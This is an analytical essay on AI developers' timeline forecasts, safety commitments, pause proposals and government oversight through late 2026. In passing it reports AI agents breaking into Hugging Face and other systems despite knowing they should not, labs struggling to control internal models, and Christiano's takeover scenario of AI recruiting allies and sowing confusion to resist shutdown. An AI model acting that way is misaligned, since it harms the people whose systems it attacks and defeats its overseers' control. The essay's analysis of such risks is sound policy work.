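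Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the same development is a reason for extra precautions. The company may be sincere about both, but the people who decide whether it has crossed the policy's threshold also run a business that depends on crossing it.

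The trust could in principle overrule them, because it appoints a majority of the board. But the seven founders keep 50.1% of the votes on shareholder matters, and Mowshowitz finds that founders and employees together can override the trust.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, Amodei argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. According to Downes (2026), he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That puts the danger between March and September 2027.

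This forecast is about a dangerous capability that doesn't require superintelligence, and it led Amodei to a more urgent position than Anthropic's threshold did. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that in June Anthropic was still planning to spend months asking governments, researchers and rivals whether a coordinated slowdown could work. Some critics saw the warnings as hype or as a business strategy.

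The September plan had three steps:

1. AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's.
2. Democratic governments and the industry jointly govern the pace of AI.
3. The United States seeks agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls on chips.

Anthropic committed to only the first step unilaterally, and it has since begun working with such evaluators. This could help outsiders learn when a threshold has been crossed, but it doesn't slow AI development. Downes doubts that the measures match the danger and quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the missing public deliberation.

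In November Amodei rejected a full stop to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely, but he didn't name a test for that belief.

He also proposed principles for legislation, including risk assessments, outside audits and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A legal speed limit would let a regulator enforce a limit on the pace of progress, which Anthropic now interprets for itself, but the law would need a better definition than Anthropic has produced so far. 龙 reports that an earlier draft bill Anthropic sent to members of Congress would let the Commerce Department halt training or use of a model that could cause more than $1 billion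 of damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The bill's trigger, expected harm, is also hard to measure but doesn't depend on what caused the acceleration.

Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace development. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a standards body that would support evaluators inside companies, and they hope to open it by early 2027. They still disagree about whether the body should run its own tests. A common standard would help with Anthropic's conditional promises, because each company would know more about the others' precautions.

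### Google DeepMind's planning assumptions

Google DeepMind's main statement of its safety strategy is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025). It covers AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, a lower level of capability than TED-AI. Shah and colleagues are highly uncertain about dates but find it plausible that such systems will arrive by 2030.

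They conclude that safety work should be ready at any time, so they concentrate on measures that engineers can quickly add to the way companies train and run models today, such as better oversight during training, monitoring of what models do, and limits on access. They think slower research, such as work on the theory of agents or on mathematical proofs that software is safe, is also worth funding, but they leave it out of their main plan.

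A company that was sure AGI would come in 2030 could start a four-year project in 2026, but one that thinks it might come in 2027 or 2040 has reason to keep a usable set of precautions at all times and improve it as it goes. As a result, methods that would take ten years to develop get less attention, although they may be the only ones that work for systems much more capable than people.

The plan also assumes that capabilities will not jump suddenly in response to gradual increases in computing power and research, so developers can learn from each generation of models before building the next. Progress may still be fast in calendar time. If AI doubles the pace of research, each step may be no bigger, but people will have half as long to study it. Shah and colleagues hope that AI will also speed up safety research, but that is harder to count on if AI is best at tasks that a computer can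 score, because many safety questions can't be scored that way.

Google's separate Frontier Safety Framework has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate. The February 2025 version gives no number for this threshold, and it warns that Google's adoption of the framework's measures may depend on whether other companies adopt them too. Without an outside assessment like METR's, nobody outside Google can tell how close the company is to the threshold.

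### Meta and Alibaba

Meta uses early dates mainly to justify spending. In June 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, moved the company's AI teams into a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Alexandr Wang. Meta had just invested about $14 billion in Wang's company, Scale AI. In a July letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had seen glimpses of its AI systems improving themselves, that superintelligence was "now in sight", and that the rest of the decade was likely to be the "decisive period". He wants everyone to have a superintelligent assistant that helps them pursue their own goals, and he contrasts this with companies that want to automate all valuable work centrally.

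A few months later he explained how the date affects Meta's budget. If superintelligence is possible in three years but Meta builds for five, he said, Meta will miss the most important technology of the time. If Meta builds too early, it might waste a couple of hundred billion dollars, which he considered the smaller risk. He told investors in October 2025 that in the worst case Meta could slow construction for a while until it needed the capacity it had already built.

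This is the same reasoning as planning for early dates because mistakes in that direction are easier to recover from, but Zuckerberg applies it only to Meta's competitive position. Extra data centres protect Meta from being late, but they also add to the stock of chips that would make a takeoff faster, and they don't prepare Meta for a model it can't control. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but had no threshold for automated AI research. Zuckerberg has reportedly opposed regulation of the kind Anthropic proposes, saying it would burden newer developers.

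Alibaba has the clearest superintelligence plan of any large Chinese developer. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was now certain but only a starting point, and that the final goal was superintelligence. He expects AI to learn from people, then act on their behalf, and finally improve itself and surpass them. Alibaba had already promised to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, and Wu said it would add more. He wants its data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022.

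Tenfold growth over ten years is about 26% a year, faster than the roughly 15% a year that the International Energy Agency projects for all data centres up to 2030. But a company that expected superintelligence in 2027 would not prepare this way. Wu gave a date for infrastructure, not for superintelligence, and did not make moving from one stage to the next depend on a safety test. His plan weakens the claim that only American companies are racing towards superintelligence, but it does not show that Alibaba is close to achieving it.

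### Which promises bind

| Developer | Promise or plan | What it depends on | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stop competing with a careful rival and assist it | Forecast: for example, over 50% chance of AGI within two years | Altman said OpenAI could not give way |
| OpenAI | Solve superintelligence alignment | Date: July 2027 | OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 |
| OpenAI | Automate an intern, then a researcher | Dates: September 2026 and March 2028 | The first is arguably met |
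| OpenAI | Halt until safeguards are adequate | Measurement: for example, progress five times as fast as in 2024 | Models of July 2026 were below the threshold |
| Anthropic | Outside review, and delay in certain cases | Measurement: doubled progress because of AI | METR carried out a review, and development continues |
| Google DeepMind | Keep safety measures ready to use | Assumption: AGI is plausible by 2030 | Nothing specific to check |
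| Meta | Build computing capacity early | Assumption: superintelligence might be three years away | Meta has spent heavily |
| Alibaba | Expand data centres tenfold | Date: 2032 | Too early to tell |

The safety promises are mostly voluntary, and each company can rewrite its own. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but Anthropic meets such legal requirements in documents separate from the policy. The policy requires Anthropic to publish every change, so outsiders can at least see when it weakens a promise.

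Commercial promises are much more binding. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. A supplier can sue if Anthropic doesn't pay, but nobody can easily sue it for failing to consider a pause. OpenAI has made binding promises about AGI, but to a business partner, Microsoft. Under their October 2025 agreement, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel verified that OpenAI had built AGI, whichever came first.

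Calendar dates are easier for outsiders to check than measurements, but they are poor triggers for safety precautions because AI may arrive before or after the date. A measured threshold takes effect sooner if progress speeds up, but it works only if someone independent can take the measurement, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic has still gone further than OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba, for which no comparable outside measurement exists.

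### Models that staff do not want to release

Companies have been more willing to delay releases than to slow research. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), described how OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. OpenAI gave up the product because of these results, rather than a date or the pace of progress, and did so despite competition from other developers. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

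Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (24 November 2026) suggests that this problem is spreading. Many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe that their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. In internal tests, both companies have found it hard to contain or control models far more powerful than their public ones. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back.

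Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but it would not slow an intelligence explosion, because the companies would still use those models to build their successors. It would also make timelines harder to estimate, because outsiders use released models to check the pace of progress. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Its policy partly addresses this by requiring the company to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed.

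The staff accounts are anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a journalist, but the accounts fit the public record. 龙 reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all broken into or damaged computer systems, even when the models "knew" they should not. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing information improperly with outside organisations, which led some colleagues to question its commitment to safety. If employees can't speak openly and companies keep their strongest models private, a company could cross its own threshold without anyone outside knowing.

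## Calls to stop, slow down or prepare

AI companies mostly decide for themselves when their safety promises apply, and many depend on what rivals do. Some researchers and campaigners outside the companies have concluded that development must stop or slow down everywhere. Others are preparing for superintelligence, because they doubt anyone can delay it or because a delay would not solve every problem.

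### MIRI's move from research to a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) wrote that until about 2022 it had mainly done technical research on how to build smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe. It then lost hope of finishing that work before someone built such AI. Harlan (2024) wrote in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* that the institute had become more pessimistic about humanity solving the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to hold back frontier AI for a very long time. MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority, though it still supported some technical research.

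This argument for a halt rests on the belief that solving alignment will take longer than building superintelligence, not on a particular date. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2045 and a solution to alignment in 2070 could support the same halt as someone who expects them in 2028 and 2040. An earlier date makes a treaty more urgent, but the case for one depends mainly on how hard alignment is. Nobody has a measurement of that difficulty comparable to METR's time horizons.

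In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) described MIRI's new objective as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI believes nothing less will prevent misaligned AI from destroying humanity. Its research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, divides the task into two steps. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to restrict dangerous AI internationally, and later use it for a coordinated halt. A government that isn't ready to support a halt might still want to be able to impose one.

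In August 2025 MIRI's Aaron Scher proposed an international body to monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict research (*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*). That November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed a draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would let people keep using today's safe AI applications but halt work on dangerous new capabilities until that work could go ahead without risking extinction, geopolitical instability or misuse. Taken literally, that condition might never be met, since people can misuse almost any powerful technology, so the governments involved would have to agree on how much risk is acceptable.

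MIRI has little money for a campaign of this size. It hoped to raise $6 million by the end of 2025 but received just over $1.8 million, plus $1.6 million in matching funds. For 2026, it planned to produce less new material and help others who were raising the alarm. Team Human, a newer campaign, demands an international agreement to slow AI down. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covered the campaign in October.

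### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

The AI Futures Project wants a long delay instead of a halt. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July that the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. The group sets out its proposal in a detailed scenario, *AI 2040*, which it calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Some readers will probably take the scenario for a forecast, as they did with *AI 2027*, because its title, "AI 2040: Plan A", also contains a year.

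In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, calls a joint regulatory regime with China the linchpin of the plan. In the plan's scenario, alarming AI advances in the late 2020s convince the US government that the situation is getting out of control. Its analysts warn that China would carry on if the United States slowed down alone, so the two countries negotiate a mutually verifiable deal that bans runaway intelligence explosions.

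*AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* describes three main parts of the mechanism: AI research becomes transparent, many companies and countries catch up to near the frontier, and controls on large data centres stop any state from secretly using one to build superintelligence. Letting others catch up is unusual for a safety plan, because in most race models extra competitors add danger. The AI Futures Project accepts the extra competitors because it also wants to stop a few executives or officials from monopolising superintelligence, and it expects verified limits to replace the race. If verification failed, however, more developers would be able to race than before.

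The podcast episode *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a plan to use an extra decade to solve alignment, spread power widely and keep the whole process reversible. AI would keep improving during that time. By the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans would have paid work, so even this slowdown would bring faster change than any period in history.

By November 2026 the group's new forecasts had overtaken the plan's schedule. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 would leave the two governments little time to negotiate. Lifland and colleagues therefore called for the whole industry to pause first, with an international agreement to follow, and said that substantially slowing down would also help. They gave two main reasons:

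- Companies are not on track to align an SAR, and using a misaligned one to build its successors would put people in an extremely bad position.
- If a company trains an SAR soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method and perhaps the model itself.

The November pause would last until governments reached the agreement, so its length would depend on how quickly they could negotiate. Companies might find an open-ended pause harder to accept than a fixed one.

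### Christiano's case for pausing now

Paul Christiano led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute before he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would control what happens on Earth, and people would have as little chance of stopping them as one person has of stopping the US military. He put the risk over those three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*.

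He told Patel that the risk of a takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10% if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these estimates imply that a takeover would follow in more than 30% of the cases where superintelligence arrives that soon. Someone who accepted his timeline but thought alignment was much easier could put the one-year risk at 1% or 2%.

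Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He argues that a company that races ahead and later slows down for safety needs good security, because otherwise an adversary could steal its models or methods and carry on. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their algorithmic work.

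He thought fixing security would take at least a few months, and possibly six to 12. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, describes the condition for resuming as readiness in both security and alignment, and there is no similar estimate for alignment. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Waiting for alignment too could make a pause much longer than the year that security alone might take.

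A pause on algorithms would let companies keep selling their current models and building data centres, so it could end with a compute overhang and very fast progress. The pause would still help if better security allowed companies to slow down again when they needed to.

Christiano also argues against waiting for clear evidence of danger. A capable AI could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between governments, companies and the public. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying that if a government then tried to shut the AI down, people on the street could not tell whether the problem was the AI or "a government abusing AI". This scenario is speculative, but the argument for acting early doesn't depend entirely on it, because a system that millions of people rely on would be difficult to stop even if it didn't resist.

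He spoke as a private citizen, not for the board, and admits that few people share his view. He thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. The main difficulty is getting that agreement, and Google DeepMind and the Chinese developers would still have to decide whether to join.

### Enforcement and rivals

Governments can limit computing power more easily than they can limit ideas, because advanced chips are scarce and large data centres are hard to hide. But a fixed limit gets weaker as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, governments would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year to keep effective compute constant.

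Scher therefore wants to restrict research as well as training. Research is much harder to police, because a small team can test some important ideas on a few processors. Scher acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

Plan A relies on openness instead. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* argues that openness would let people find out which research is frightening and stop doing it. But any country that plans to break the agreement can also learn from published research. Christiano wants companies to guard their methods much more closely, so the two proposals conflict if governments try to follow both at once. Governments could follow them in sequence, with secrecy until a deal exists and openness once inspectors are in place.

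The most common objection to slowing down is that China would continue. A memo that MIRI updated in October 2026 collects statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures as evidence that China has been willing to engage on AI governance since at least 2017. But such statements are easy to make, and a country that is behind has an obvious reason to want the leader to stop. The statements do show that American officials shouldn't assume China would refuse a deal. Agreeing to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would be much stronger evidence of China's willingness.

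Plan A proposes that neither the United States nor China slow down alone. Christiano argues that racing with poor security helps the rival, because China may soon obtain any method that American companies discover. His argument doesn't apply to what China can develop by itself. If Chinese companies could reach superintelligence only a few months after American ones without stealing anything, an American pause would have to be short unless Chinese companies paused too.

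### Problems that cannot wait for AI

A successful pause would mainly give people more time to work on alignment and security. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* covers what else they should do before superintelligence arrives. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that AI capable of doing research will compress about a century of technological progress into a few years. If a century of change took ten years, a law that took five years to pass would apply to a world that had changed as much as it normally would in 50.

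"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" calls the hard decisions of this period "grand challenges". Besides AI takeover, these include new weapons of mass destruction, AI-assisted dictatorship, competition for resources in space, and the moral status of digital minds. Some of these problems can sensibly be left to a superintelligence that would understand them better than any human. How to settle distant planets, for example, could wait if nobody took irreversible steps in the meantime.

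People can't wait for AI to solve a problem if it arrives before AI is good enough to help, or if the opportunity to solve it closes early. An engineered pandemic could happen while AI is still better at biology than at advising governments. Countries might agree to share the resources of space while none of them knows who will get there first, but once one country is ahead, it would have much less reason to sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse also want to change when and how people use AI for help, for instance by getting decision-makers to adopt good AI advice sooner.

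Much of this preparation would be useful whether superintelligence arrived in 2028 or 2040. The work is also broad, and Forethought is small. Its plans for 2026, described in its *2025 Fundraiser*, included work with AI companies on safeguards against power grabs, research on making deals with AI systems, and space governance. If an SAR arrives in 2027, most of that research will have had only a year or two to influence anyone.

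### Moving money and careers

Belief in early dates has also changed how some organisations use staff and money. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, announced in 2025 that it would focus on helping people make the transition to AGI go well, because it thought AGI was plausible by 2030. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe the aim of its podcast as helping the world "safely navigate the transition to transformative AI". The organisation kept its older advice on other problems online but put less effort into it. The main loss was breadth, because fewer readers will now discover careers in global health or animal welfare through the organisation.

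Shorter timelines also change which careers make sense. Someone who starts a four-year doctorate in autumn 2026 will finish in 2030, after many of the dates in current forecasts. But if AGI takes until 2040, someone who skipped the doctorate may have spent ten years less qualified than they could have been.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is one of the largest funders of AI safety. In early 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and planned to spend about $40 million on them within five months. It had already funded AI safety for around a decade, so expecting AGI soon may explain why it planned to spend the money so quickly better than it explains why it chose AI safety.

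It also continued to fund global health, so the safety research can be compared with what the same money would do there. A typical estimate for the best health charities is roughly $5,000 per life saved, so $40 million would save about 8,000 people. To save as many people on average, the safety research would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by about one in a million. Nobody can measure a reduction that small, whereas health charities can count the mosquito nets they deliver.

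### RAND's triggers

RAND's 2026 review advises governments not to wait until experts agree on a date. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to a conflict over Taiwan or an attack on the scale of 9/11, events that officials prepare for even if they seem unlikely. They also want forecasters to estimate how particular decisions would change the outcome, because an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance still knows little about whether a policy would help.

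One proposal is to base different decisions on different kinds of evidence. Governments would tighten safety and security when AI gains capabilities that change the threat, such as those that give attackers an advantage in cybersecurity. Workforce policy could respond to actual job losses and productivity, while investment in innovation would continue whatever the expected date.

Sarma and colleagues at RAND give two examples of triggers that should make planners reconsider longer timelines. One is AI completing software projects that last several weeks on its own, which has arguably happened for work that is easy to check. The other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. At Anthropic, the share of research and development work led by Claude had passed 26% by August. A straight-line projection of its growth since February reaches 50% in about February 2027, and an S-shaped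 curve reaches it in October 2026. "Led" may not mean the same as "substantially automated", and Anthropic is only one company, but officials who use the second trigger should already be planning for it.

A trigger is most useful when someone has already decided what to do once it is reached. RAND's two examples only require planners to revise their assumptions. Governments could attach actions to these triggers, such as compulsory inspections when AI does half of a company's research. Sarma and colleagues admit that if AGI arrives within one to four years, governments would have to compress much of this preparation radically, or events might overtake it.

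### What governments have done

The US government has moved towards more oversight in 2026, though nearly all of it is voluntary. In June, President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance on the tech* (Cameron, 2026). By October, officials had carried out voluntary reviews of leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

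On 29 September Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition. In official US documents, the phrase therefore covers AI in general, including today's chatbots. In October, The Information described the administration's "first system for policing" superintelligence developers, which meant oversight of companies such as OpenAI, not a policy that begins when AI greatly outperforms people.

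That system rests on an accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed on the same day as the order. They agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

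In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that it has no statutory authority. Scott Kupor, one of its leaders, told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that fixed rules could quickly become obsolete and that "we need to win". He and other officials think securities law gives audits and reports to company boards real force. An executive who hides a known danger from shareholders could face a lawsuit, but securities law protects investors, and a risk to everyone else may not affect the share price until it is too late to prevent the harm.

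The force has 120 days for its work, which takes it to about the start of February 2027. On 3 December the White House published the first deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
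| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of independent board members to review compliance |

These dates are early enough to matter even if an SAR arrives in 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the companies can withdraw. There are also doubts about the government's own experts. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which is supposed to be independent, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

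Britain has put more emphasis on AI that improves itself. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of it. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 is a reasonable place to start because it includes the United States and China. However, its leaders usually meet late in the year, and enforcing a slowdown would require inspectors and penalties as well as a statement of principles.

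### The cost of crying wolf

Public warnings about 2027 could damage the campaigns behind them if what they warn of does not happen that year. By Christiano's own figures, superintelligence will most likely not arrive within a year. How much a year without it should reduce confidence in him depends on the forecast his is compared with. The table assumes that a listener initially considers Christiano and an invented sceptic equally likely to be right.

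| Event that does not happen | Christiano's probability | Sceptic's probability | Confidence in Christiano afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover within a year | 10% | 1% | 48% |
| Superintelligence within a year, at the current pace | 33% | 2% | 40% |
| AI takeover within three years, at full speed | 50% | 3% | 34% |

A year without a takeover should hardly change anyone's mind, and Christiano would still have a fair amount of credibility even after three. But many people will remember only that an expert predicted disaster. Patel's episode is titled *We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government*, which is accurate but easy to misremember as a prediction.

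Mowshowitz thinks some people have already overreacted by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility. Campaigners can reduce the damage by giving probabilities and by saying in advance what they would conclude from a year in which little happens. They can also base their demands on things that have already happened, such as break-ins at AI companies, which justify better security whenever superintelligence arrives.

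If developers pause and no disaster follows, critics may say the danger was never real, and nobody will be able to check what would have happened without the pause.

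## Whether beliefs about timelines drive strategy

Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is building data centres early because superintelligence might be three years away. Lifland and colleagues want a pause because they expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. In both cases the plan appears to follow from the date, but the plan could have come first. A company already committed to building something very expensive has a reason to tell investors that it will work soon, and a campaigner who wants a treaty has a reason to say that time is short.

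Dates and plans could be connected in at least three ways, and more than one can apply to the same person.

| Possible connection | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| People sincerely believe a date and plan around it | They spend in line with it, change their plans when it moves, and accept losses because of it |
| An early date helps to raise money, recruit staff or win political favour | Dates are early and hard to check, and the organisations that most need money give the earliest ones |
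| Forecasts change what they predict | Investment or restraint follows a prominent forecast, and progress then speeds up or slows down |

A large order for chips fits all three, so the useful evidence comes from cases where the expectations differ.

### The commercial-motive argument

Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers saw company leaders' early dates as marketing, and noted that such predictions help to justify enormous investments. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) develops this into a theory. Ordinary hype ends soon, when a product disappoints people and investors leave. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can check the promise now and investment can continue for much longer. A company that promises AGI can also redefine its goal to avoid a clear failure, which would be harder if it had promised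 better insulin. The promise also gives investors a moral argument, since taking extreme risks looks like a duty if humanity's future depends on the technology.

The theory fits Safe Superintelligence well, because its founders gave neither a year nor a definition, but it fits Dario Amodei's forecasts less well, since some of them had deadlines only months away.

If companies gave dates mainly to raise money, those that need the most money should give the earliest dates. OpenAI and Anthropic do not fit this pattern. Fortune contrasts Sam Altman's forecast of 2030 with Amodei's expectation that AI will beat people at almost everything by 2027. Yet OpenAI expects to burn $278 billion, while Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and $131 billion in hand, according to Mowshowitz. This is only one pair, though, and Elon Musk, who has also raised a great deal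 of money, has given some of the earliest dates.

Some beliefs about timelines also predate the companies. In 2001, nine years before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, so a wish to sell DeepMind's work cannot explain his forecast.

Anthropic's prospectus is some evidence against the theory that warnings of catastrophe are marketing, meant to make AI sound powerful. Mowshowitz finds that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and what Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. If Anthropic used fear to attract investors, it would probably have written more about the danger there, although lawyers also shape such documents. The prospectus does describe AI improving AI as central to the business, so investors read more about fast progress than about its dangers.

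### What company leaders predicted

The longer version of Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 failed forecasts, including six by Musk, three by Eliezer Yudkowsky and two each by Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg. A list of misses can't show anyone's success rate. It is also weak evidence that commercial motives lead people to predict AI progress too early, because it includes people with no AI product to sell, such as Yudkowsky, who campaigns against building superintelligence, and the academics Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky.

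Scorecards can be unfair in other ways. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* marks Altman wrong for a 2023 remark that AGI could arrive by 2025, even though he didn't say it would. It also treats his phrase "a few thousand days" as a prediction about AGI, when he was writing about superintelligence. The record is mixed when each leader is judged by what they actually described.

| Leader and date | Prediction | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
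|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, August 2023 | A model could pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation | August 2025 to August 2026 | Arguably met |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence possible in "a few thousand days" | Early 2030s | Open |
| Musk, November 2024 | AGI by 2026, superintelligence by 2029 | End of 2026 and 2029 | Less than a month left for AGI |
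| Hassabis, January 2025 | AGI with all human cognitive abilities in about three to five years | 2028 to 2030 | Open |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Missed |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI that matches Nobel laureates in most fields | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Arguably met in mathematics, but not in most fields |
| Altman, June 2025 | Systems that find novel insights, likely in 2026 | End of 2026 | Met |

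The leaders have done better at predicting particular abilities than at predicting when AI will surpass people in general. Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code is a partial exception, because it was far too high for the industry but much closer for his own company. Keenable puts the highest public figures for large technology companies at 25% to 30%. Fortune reported in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that engineers at Anthropic merged.

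Critics also suspect that forecasts always put AGI a few years away. In January 2025 Amodei expected models to be better than people at almost everything within two or three years, according to Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025). A year later he gave one to two years for Nobel-level AI across several fields. Both ranges end around January 2028, so the end date did not move later, although Anthropic had told the White House to expect such systems by early 2027.

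Demis Hassabis's forecasts for AGI have been fairly steady too. In 2023 he expected it in five to ten years, or 2028 to 2033. In autumn 2024 he spoke of about ten years. His January 2025 forecast extended to 2030, and in October 2026 he suggested late 2028 or 2029. His latest definition of AGI seems slightly looser than the one he gave in January 2025, which required every cognitive ability that people have.

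### What the spending implies

Financial commitments are harder to fake than forecasts. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has at least $475 billion of cloud commitments, or up to $750 billion with chip leases. The company owes much of this whether or not it uses the computing power, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice.

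Even so, Anthropic has bought far less computing power than Amodei's boldest scenario would require. He explained why on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027, and Anthropic would need to order about $5 trillion of computing power over five years. The company would then go bankrupt if revenue came to only $800 billion, or if his "country of geniuses in a data center" arrived a year late. He therefore plans for hundreds of billions instead.

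A simple rule shows why a sincere believer might hold back. Suppose computing power costs $1 and earns $2 if customers want it, but nothing otherwise. Buying it pays only if:

chance that customers want it > cost ÷ revenue = 50%

Anthropic says it currently makes a little over $2 for each dollar it spends on computing. If a company in that position saw a 40% chance of a huge jump in demand in 2027, it would be sensible not to buy the capacity to meet it. The danger of bankruptcy raises how likely the jump must be to justify buying, while the fear of losing to a rival lowers it.

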